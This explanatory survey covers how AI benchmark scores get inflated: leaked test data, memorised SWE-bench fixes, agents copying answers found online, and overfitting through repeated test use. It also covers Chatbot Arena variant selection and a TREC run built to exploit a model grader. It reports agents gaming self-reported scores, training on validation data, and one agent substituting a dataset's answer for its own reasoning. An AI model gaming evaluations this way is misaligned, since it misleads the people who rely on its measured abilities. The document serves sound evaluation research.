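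Developers have the training data and mostly search it for text that matches the test items. A program searches for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each item. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and for GPT-4 it searched for matching runs of 50 characters. The method is fast, but it misses questions that have been slightly reworded. It also wrongly flags unrelated multiple-choice questions that share answer options such as "True, True" and "False, False".

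Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test problems, and its GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. (Training on the original wording raised it to 100%.) In one problem, for example, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day." The rest of that problem was reworded similarly, with the same numbers and answer, and a search for ten-word runs shared by both versions finds nothing. The researchers were deliberately trying to inflate the score, so this is a worst case and not an estimate of the effect of accidental contamination.

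A search by meaning catches more. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but that threshold is hard to set. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra questions but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Translating the questions into Chinese hid nearly all of them from an embedding model built for English.

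Their own method uses embeddings only to make a shortlist, then has a strong language model such as GPT-4 decide whether two texts are the same question. They tested it on pairs of questions, half of them reworded or translated copies and half random. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of copies found with the share of flagged pairs that were copies, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The new method scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and the search for ten-word runs scored 0.

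Finding leaked test questions requires deciding what counts as a copy. In one GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. GSM8K's training set has a problem about Diane, who is 16 and at 30 will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. A model that has memorised the steps for Diane's problem can solve Emil's by swapping the numbers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether training on such a similar problem is contamination or ordinary practice.

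Outsiders can't usually search the training data at all. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to do without it. The order of the questions in a test file is normally arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. A model that trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which. The test goes like this:

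1. Cut the file into blocks, keeping the published order. With 50 blocks, GSM8K gives about 26 questions in each.
2. Compute the probability that the model assigns to the text of each block as published.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times (250 in their audit) and compute the average log probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Check whether, across all the blocks, the model prefers the published order by more than chance would explain.

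The method lets the tester set the rate of false alarms in advance, as long as the order of the test questions is arbitrary. To see what it misses, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. They detected all seven sets that they had included ten or more times, but none of the three that they had included once. In a follow-up with fewer copies, they detected some sets at two copies, and the method became reliable at about four.

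When they ran the test on models that were already public, they found no sign of GSM8K in Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. This is consistent with the GSM1k results, where those two models scored 2.5 and 2.7 points lower than on GSM8K, within the range of chance. But the Mistral family as a whole did show drops. Training on reworded problems, or picking the model version with the best GSM8K score, would produce such drops without being detected, because the method detects only copies that keep the wording and the order. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which companies with closed models often don't provide.

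A cruder approach is to give the model the start of a test item and see whether it can finish it word for word. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models complete items from a benchmark's training set and from its test set. If the results are similar, the model may have trained on neither set or on both. They caution that a high score doesn't prove cheating, since training on a benchmark's training set is acceptable. A model that trained on reworded items, however, would not be able to complete the originals.

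### Five copies in the pretraining data

All of these methods work backwards from a finished model. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, instead leaked test problems on purpose and followed the effect through the later stages of training.

The researchers started with four small models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma3, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. All had been through pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers continued pretraining each model for another 25 billion tokens, once with clean data and once with five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, mixed in. They scattered the copies through the first 2 billion tokens, so each contaminated model then trained on more than 23 billion tokens of clean text.

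The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test problems appeared in training, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion training tokens, their scores did not differ consistently from those of their uncontaminated counterparts, so a check for inflated scores at that point would not have detected the contamination.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the kind of further training that nearly every released model gets, using only the official training problems. Some models learned to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Others wrote their own solutions and got a reward when a program found the answer correct (reinforcement learning). With either method, the contaminated models pulled ahead again, which showed that the extra pretraining had hidden the effect of the leak without removing it. Their lead was more than 2 points in every case but one and reached 4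 points for the smallest Qwen model.

These gaps are small for a test of this size. If a model gets about half of GSM8K right, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 3.8 points by the researchers' formula, which leaves out variation between training runs. The result is believable because it points the same way across two model families and two subjects.

After fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the tests that had leaked. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two that had not, HumanEval for programming and GSM-Plus for mathematics. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something useful from the leaked problems. The GSM-Plus evidence is doubtful because the test consists of edited GSM8K problems, and a model that has memorized the originals could have an advantage. HumanEval is the better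 check because it has no such connection to MBPP.

In the mathematics tests, larger models showed a larger excess gain on the leaked set after fine-tuning, but a smaller one after reinforcement learning. Whether either trend continues in models hundreds of times larger is unknown. Real leaks can also involve more copies, later exposure or reworded text.

Much more blatant evidence appeared in November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models, which have been through pretraining only. One such model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from the Chinese company Baidu, answered the first question in the GSM8K test set and then wrote out the second and third with their worked solutions, although neither was in the prompt. It also reproduced a programming problem that the prompt did not contain. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's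 experiment, five copies gave the base models no measurable advantage, so this model probably saw the test more often or later in training, though larger models also memorise more from the same exposure. GSM8K had long since stopped distinguishing the best models from one another, so the recitation matters mainly as a warning about the model's scores on other public tests.

### OpenAI gives up SWE-bench Verified

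By 2026, developers were comparing their best models on longer tasks, many of them in programming. One of the standard tests was SWE-benchVerified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the system gets a description of a real problem and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests the system cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed the flawed ones.

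On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and advised other developers to do the same. It cited two problems that make each other worse.

The first was that many tasks were still flawed. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for instance, would run only if the new code contained a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. If all 82 are impossible to solve from the description, no system can legitimately score above 83.6%. The best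 score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

The second reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects and their fixes are public. A model that has memorized the real fix can reproduce the function's name, which can help it pass a flawed task that skill alone could not solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, though some may have been lucky guesses. One of the 31, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django having added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

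OpenAI then looked for the same thing in other companies' models. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details itself. All three models could recite parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after a short hint. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini reproduced the description and fix for a task from its identification number alone.

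Language models did most of the questioning and rating here, but anyone can check the examples by comparing the recited text with the public fix. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite, and it had no new, matched set of tasks to measure the difference, as Scale had with GSM1k.

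OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same procedure had found fewer and milder cases and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Meanwhile, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system with that score must have passed at least a third of them. Leaks could explain this, but so could lax tests, since some of the broken tasks accept incomplete fixes.

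### Answers found during the test

A system with web access can find a test's answers without having trained on them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity on three tests that developers had also used for models without web access. They logged every page the agents retrieved and checked whether it was a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets.

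On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, each agent found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In one case the agent worked out its own answer, noticed that the dataset's answer was different, and gave the dataset's answer instead. Restricting access to a test doesn't prevent this, because anyone with permission to download it can upload a public copy.

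Han and colleagues reran the questions for which an agent had found a copy, this time with Hugging Face blocked, to check whether those questions were just easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is only about half a point. The researchers still consider this important because one point can change the order of the leading systems on that test.

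The true effect may be larger, because the check covered only one site. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited the agents to pages from before each test's release. This suggests that later pages, such as copies and discussions of the questions, had helped, though some may have helped for legitimate reasons. In mid-2025, agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. An agent with a better browser could read them.

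Neither searches of the training data nor the question-order test can detect this kind of leak, because the system gets the answer only while it is taking the test. An evaluator has to log the pages an agent visits or block the sites known to host the test, though with blocking the agent can still reach any copies on personal blogs and in research papers.

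## ImageNet, Kaggle and Chatbot Arena: choosing a system by its test score

Even when no test question leaks, a developer who keeps the best-scoring of many versions will usually report too high a score, because part of that version's lead is luck.

### The best of 100 equal prompts

Suppose the refund team writes 100 prompts for its classifier and tests each one on the 200 tickets that staff labelled. Suppose also that every prompt would be right on 80% of all future tickets. Each prompt then gets 160 of the 200 tickets right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), which is about 5.7 tickets or 2.8 percentage points. If the prompts make independent errors, the highest of the 100 scores will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 87%. The prompt with that score is no better than the other 99 and would score about 80% on a new set of tickets.

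The usual margin of error is valid only if the team picked the prompt before seeing any scores. Here, a score of 87% on 200 tickets gives a range of about 82% to 92%, which excludes the true figure.

The size of the test matters more than the number of prompts tried. With 10 prompts, the winning prompt would score about 84%, and with 1,000, about 89%. With 100 prompts and 2,000 tickets, it would score only 82%.

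In practice some prompts are better than others. If their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of 100 will score between 88% and 89%, but its true accuracy will be about 83%. Choosing by score is worth doing, since it gained the team 3 points, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as the system's accuracy. The team should treat the 200 tickets as a tuning set and label some more for the final figure.

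Prompts for the same model rarely make independent errors, because most wordings will fail on a confusing ticket. If the test happens to contain few confusing tickets, all 100 scores rise together, so the winner gets ahead only through luck that differs between prompts. If the correlation between any two prompts' marks is *r*, the winner's expected lead shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). The best of 100 would then score about 85% at a correlation of 0.5, and 82% at 0.9.

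### When each try depends on the last

In this example the team wrote all its prompts before it saw a score. When systems are fixed in advance, the chance that one system's score on *n* cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²*n*), by a standard inequality. With *k* systems, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Solving for ε shows that the worst error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*), so going from 100 systems to 10,000 raises it by only about 40%.

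Most developers look at each score before deciding what to try next, and this can do far more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a yes/no test that requires no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit many sets of random answers and note the score of each.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each test case, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

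Each kept set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores on a test of 200 cases. The true accuracy is 50% throughout, since all the answers are guesses.

| Random sets submitted | Best single set | Majority vote of the kept sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 59% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 90% |

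In general, the error from such an attack can grow as √(*k* / *n*), so 100 times as many tries can make it ten times as large. Few developers would submit random answers, but many check which models scored well and then combine several of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attack resembles this practice.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes/no label. They generated all the data at random, so no classifier could really beat 50%. The analyst split the cases into a training half and a held-out half, and kept only measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both. A simple vote of the 500 strongest scored over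 63% on the held-out half, because the analyst had used those cases to choose which measurements to keep, even without training on them in the ordinary sense.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to keep using a held-out set safely, which they call a reusable holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set, but can consult the held-out set only through a program. Each time the analyst asks for the accuracy of a classifier, or some other average, the program follows these steps:

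1. It computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two are close (within 4 points in the experiment, give or take some random noise), it returns the training-set answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
3. If they are further apart, the analyst has overfitted. The program returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
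4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any individual. If an answer hardly depends on any one case, the analyst can't use it to learn the quirks of particular cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few enough of them reveal overfitting.

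In the simulation, this method removed nearly all of the false 13 points. When the researchers gave 20 of the measurements a weak real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, which suggests that the method can work in practice on datasets smaller than the theory requires.

The organiser of a competition can't use this method directly, because entrants submit only their answers and the organiser has no training score to compare. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this situation. It handles each submission as follows:

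1. Score the submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, show the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

A team that submits random answers now learns almost nothing, since most submissions only return a number it already has. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed best score is at most the cube root of (log *k*) / *n*, up to small factors, even if every submission depends on the earlier results. In a second version of the Ladder, the organiser doesn't have to choose a margin, because the program requires an improvement of more than one standard error.

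They tested this version with 4,000 hidden labels. Under the voting attack, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as that of the best random guess. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay mainly shows that using the Ladder does no harm.

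*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that a participant with several accounts can get around the Ladder, and that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Even with the Ladder, the refund team's winning prompt would still show a score several points too high. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can bring the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), even for systems fixed in advance. The Ladder prevents the much faster growth in error that comes from adapting to the scores, but only more test cases can reduce the remaining error.

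### ImageNet and Kaggle

Most organisers rely on simpler defences, mainly hidden labels and a limit on submissions. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the best-known test of image recognition in the 2010s. Teams could send two submissions a week to the server that held the test labels. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, though the limit allowed about 48. They barred the team for a year.

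Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google. On a test of 100,000 images, the best scorer among 200 equally good systems with independent errors would gain just under 0.2 points by luck. A gain that small is almost no evidence of how well a system recognises images, but it would have accounted for most of Baidu's lead.

By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models on ImageNet for years, and many suspected that part of the progress was overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set. They followed the procedure used to create ImageNet's validation set, whose labels are public and which most papers had used as their test set. They took 10,000 new images from the same photo site and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels with the same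 instructions.

Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 points, about as much as accuracy had risen in five years. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old images, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to adapt to the test. The results for CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, followed the same pattern.

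Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were a little harder. To test this, they built two more versions from the same pool of photographs, using images that a larger share of the workers had agreed on. The average drop was 12 points on the main version but only 3 on the second. On the third, which had the clearest images, models scored 2 points higher than on the original. The labels were correct in all three. Some overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would make the absolute scores wrong but would not affect the ranking or the measured progress.

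Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because the old and new cases come from the same pool. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which cases are in which part. During the contest they see only their scores on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. The public leaderboard lists each entrant's highest public score across several submissions, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025).

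*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, focusing on the 34 that used plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about 2 percentage points and was as likely to be negative as positive. The other five had larger gaps, but also obvious faults. One had not split its cases properly, and the other four had very small tests or data from only a few people. One of those four had only 90 cases in its public part.

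Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In the four largest accuracy competitions, one of which received more than 35,000 submissions, the leaders' public scores were too high by at most about 1 point. Even small gaps can be statistically significant with tests this large, and many were larger than chance would explain. They therefore claim only that overfitting was too small to change the conclusions, not that there was none. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

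A small effect can still decide a close contest. In a 2014 Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting, since the team had said it adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

### Why reuse did less harm than feared

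One reason is the size of the tests. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, even if the models made independent errors. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 models on it, each with a typical accuracy of 75.6%, and have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 point of the model's true accuracy. That calculation assumes that the researchers chose all the models in advance.

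The models also make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 62%. By the formula for correlated prompts, this similarity cuts the winner's luck by roughly a third. Their own calculation, which makes fewer assumptions, shows that the similarity quadruples the number of models researchers can safely test.

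Having more possible answers also makes it harder to overfit to a reused test set. In a yes/no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 categories it rules out only one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that extra categories limit how much an attacker can gain from the scores.

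The last explanation comes from Blum and Hardt, who suggest that a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues consider this plausible but found little evidence to favour it over the explanation that the models are similar.

Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their evidence doesn't quite support that doubt, because it comes from Kaggle, which already had such limits. Kaggle restricted how often people could submit, and entrants knew that a hidden test set would decide the prizes, so they had good reason not to optimize for the public score. A developer who tries 100 prompts on 200 cases has neither these safeguards nor a large test set.

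### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena scores models by users' votes. It has no fixed set of questions to overfit, because users write their own prompts. But each score depends on a limited number of votes, so a company that can enter many versions and publish only the best one benefits from luck in the same way as the refund team.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could do this. They collected a sample of the site's battles between January and March 2025 and identified the anonymous models by company. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. The site didn't require companies to publish the results of every variant. The researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had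 its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the effect of luck alone by entering the same Cohere model in Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so luck could explain the 17-point difference. Two different versions of a larger model, also entered for the study, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

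With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a true lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes, which is a small difference in quality but enough to pass several competitors. The researchers' own simulation is harder to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

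LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any company was free to submit more models. It said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them. It also objected to the simulation, arguing that a company doesn't distort anything by entering its strongest model.

That last objection is partly right. The simulated variants differed in quality, so part of the simulated gain came from finding a better model, just as the refund team gained 3 real points by choosing among unequal prompts. The rest was luck, and the published score combines the two. The effect of luck should fade if enough new votes are added to the score after the release, but the ranking attracts the most attention at launch.

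Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. If a company tested only three variants in total, its expected gain from luck would fall from about 20 points to about 9. Publishing every score would also let readers see how many variants a company had tested to get its result.

Companies that test private variants get data as well as scores, because they can collect the prompts that users send to their models. The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This advantage is separate from that of picking a variant that scored well by luck, and new votes won't remove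 it, because the new prompts resemble the old ones.

### Research agents that choose by validation score

AI agents now do much of this trying and choosing. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests them on 75 old Kaggle competitions and awards medals by comparing their results with the private leaderboards. An agent typically writes a program, scores it on a validation set, revises it many times and submits the version that scored best.

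Toledo and colleagues (2025) compared this way of choosing with picking the final version by its test score. Picking by test score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA_2* (2026), a later paper on such agents. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report themselves and using the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the winner.

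The figure probably overstates the loss, because picking versions by their test score favors lucky ones. Some of the extra medals must have gone to versions that were just lucky on the private leaderboard. Medals can also exaggerate small differences, since a version with a slightly lower score can miss a medal when many entrants are close together.

A more recent experiment found much less overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus build models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents made up to several hundred attempts at each task and saw a validation score for each one, but never the validation cases. The researchers then tested the best models on another set that the agents knew nothing about, and the scores were close to the validation scores on all eight tasks.

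They then replaced the score with a single bit showing only whether the agent's new model had beaten its previous best, a stricter form of the Ladder. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on every task. In the five classification tasks, the gap between the validation score and the independent check was at most 1.9 points.

The one-bit version also shows why limited feedback prevents overfitting. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts and seven of them set a new record. The first attempt always counts as a record, so the agent learns only which six of the other 49 set records from the validation set. There are about 14 million possibilities, and each leads the agent to one model. The final model is therefore one of at most 14 million that were determined before anyone looked at the validation set, so the rule for tries fixed in advance applies. With 5,000 validation cases, we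 can be 95% confident that the errors in all seven record scores are at most 4.7 points. This assumes that the agent's underlying model hadn't already seen the validation cases in training.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting by giving the agents the validation cases themselves and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. The agents often trained on those cases, and in 38 of the 102 models examined, the validation result was more than 10% better than the independent one. The researchers could detect this by having a second agent rebuild each model from a description of at most 128 tokens, without access to the validation set. The rebuilt models fell short in all 38 cases, and in only 6 of the other 64.

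These results agree with those of Toledo and colleagues if the main danger is access to the validation data rather than the number of attempts. The agents in the newer experiment got their scores from a program they couldn't change, on sets of at least 5,000 cases, whereas the agents that *AIRA_2* describes reported their own scores. But Bertran and colleagues didn't rerun the Kaggle tasks, so this explanation hasn't been tested on them.

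An agent can also learn test results that it isn't allowed to use. In *ASIA*, Piga and Forgione (2026) had an agent build models of physical systems, such as a small drone, and told it to choose among them only by their validation scores. They also logged the test scores during the search to follow its progress, and they acknowledge that these may have influenced the agent's reasoning. Keeping the test from the agent would prevent that, but they also note that the agent may know from published papers which methods have already done well on the same test.

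## TREC 2024: a search competition graded by a language model

At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's yearly competition for search systems, a language model wrote the answer key for all 301 queries. NIST's assessors independently wrote a second key for 27 of them. Researchers have since used the two keys to debate whether search research still needs human assessors, and to show what happens when a system includes the model that grades it.

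### How TREC scores a search system

The dispute concerns only the search step of TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and then writes an answer based on them. The organisers took the queries from recent Bing search logs, misspellings included, and supplied about 114 million passages to search. For each query, a system returned 100 passages in order of likely relevance. One system's lists for all the queries are called a run, and a team could submit several runs.

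Assessors could not grade all 114 million passages, so the organisers pooled the top 20 from every run and had them grade only the pool, which averaged 332 passages per query. Each grade, called a relevance judgment, is 0 if the passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is on the topic but contains no part of an answer, 2 if it contains at least part of an answer but is unclear or padded with other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers at least part of it.

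The organisers turn these grades into a score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when a run places the best passages nearer the top. To calculate it, they divide the grade of the passage at each rank *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), add up the results, and divide the total by the highest total that any order could give. Suppose only two passages are relevant to a query, one with grade 3 and one with grade 2. A run that places the grade 3 passage first and the grade 2 passage third gets 3/1 + 2/2 = 4. The ideal order places them first and second and gets 3/1 + 2/1.58 = 4.26, so the run's NDCG is 4/4.26, or 0.94. The run's overall score is its average NDCG over all queries.

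The language model's grades came from UMBRELA, an open-source tool that reproduces a method Microsoft developed for Bing. UMBRELA sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a query, one passage and the definitions of the four grades. GPT-4o's instructions are to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to return only a grade.

### The claim that UMBRELA can replace assessors

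Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, scored 77 runs from 19 teams with both keys on the 27 queries that people had graded without help. For NDCG on the top 20 passages, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89, which means that the keys ranked only about 5.5% of pairs of runs in opposite order. On two measures that cover all 100 passages, tau was 0.94 and 0.93. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole runs perform.

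The claim applies only to scores averaged over many queries. On single queries, tau averaged 0.55, which suggests that much of the disagreement cancels out when the scores are combined. With nine queries instead of 27, the tau for whole runs fell to about 0.77.

UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. For an average query, it gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 110 passages, while the assessors gave those grades to 84. Leniency doesn't change the ranking of runs if it raises all their scores equally. Some of the disagreements were human mistakes. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about cancer in people of Eastern European Jewish descent, and UMBRELA gave it 0.

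Upadhyay and colleagues had no second group of assessors to grade the same queries. They acknowledge that they lacked this important comparison, because people also disagree about relevance, and two answer keys written by people might not have matched much better than 0.89. Soboroff, who had argued against model-written answer keys, was one of the study's eight authors.

### Disagreement about the best runs

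In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute the conclusion. They confirm that the two rankings agree well overall, but object that this is weak evidence about the best systems. A competition attracts some weak runs that score below the strong ones under any key, and each such pair raises tau. A researcher with a new method, however, usually has to show that it beats the best existing ones.

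Among the top 60 runs by human grades, tau was 0.84, and the human and UMBRELA grades ordered about 8% of pairs differently. Among the top 20, tau was 0.51, and they ordered 24% of pairs differently. The run that UMBRELA graded highest came fifth by human grades, and the run that the assessors graded highest came sixth by UMBRELA's.

Agreement would be lower among the top runs even if UMBRELA were unbiased, because their scores are similar and 27 queries is a small sample. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise could explain some of the differences and point out that the original study gave no margins of error. The low figures therefore don't prove that UMBRELA misjudged the best runs, but they give little support for using it to decide which of two leading systems is better.

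Earlier competitions show a similar pattern. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared human grades with GPT-4's for five TREC competitions held between 2019 and 2023. Tau was between 0.80 and 0.90 for NDCG, but agreement was usually weaker on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. Some runs moved by more than 40 places on at least one score.

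They also checked whether GPT-4's grades would lead researchers to report improvements that human grades don't support. They took the pairs of runs that did not differ significantly by human grades and retested them with GPT-4's grades, using the same number of queries. Depending on the year, 36% to 67% of those pairs appeared to differ significantly on NDCG. But people and GPT-4 had graded different queries, so some of the disagreement must come from the queries.

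### A run that used a judge to rank its results

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered a run in the 2024 competition, called uwc1, to test whether a system could exploit an automatic grader. They built it in four steps:

1. They pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, which used a variety of search methods.
2. GPT-4o graded every passage in the pool, using a prompt from an earlier study of model judges.
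3. GPT-4o compared the passages with the highest grades in pairs.
4. They sorted the passages by the results of those comparisons, then by grade, and broke any remaining ties by the passages' positions in the preliminary runs.

The run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the assessors'. It used the same model as UMBRELA for the same task, which was apparently enough to produce this gap even though its prompt was different. Keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would therefore probably not have prevented the problem.

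For its second run, uwc2, the same team used a model to re-rank the passages in the organisers' baseline run by relevance. Re-ranking moved the run from 9th place to 4th by human grades, and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. A model judge can therefore improve a search system, which gives developers good reason to include one even if they have no interest in gaming a test.

### Re-ranking every run with UMBRELA

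Clarke and Dietz then simulated a competition in which every team had done this. They sorted the passages in each run by UMBRELA's grades, kept the original order among passages with the same grade, and scored the new runs with both keys. The table gives Kendall's tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings.

| Runs compared | Original runs | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
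| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

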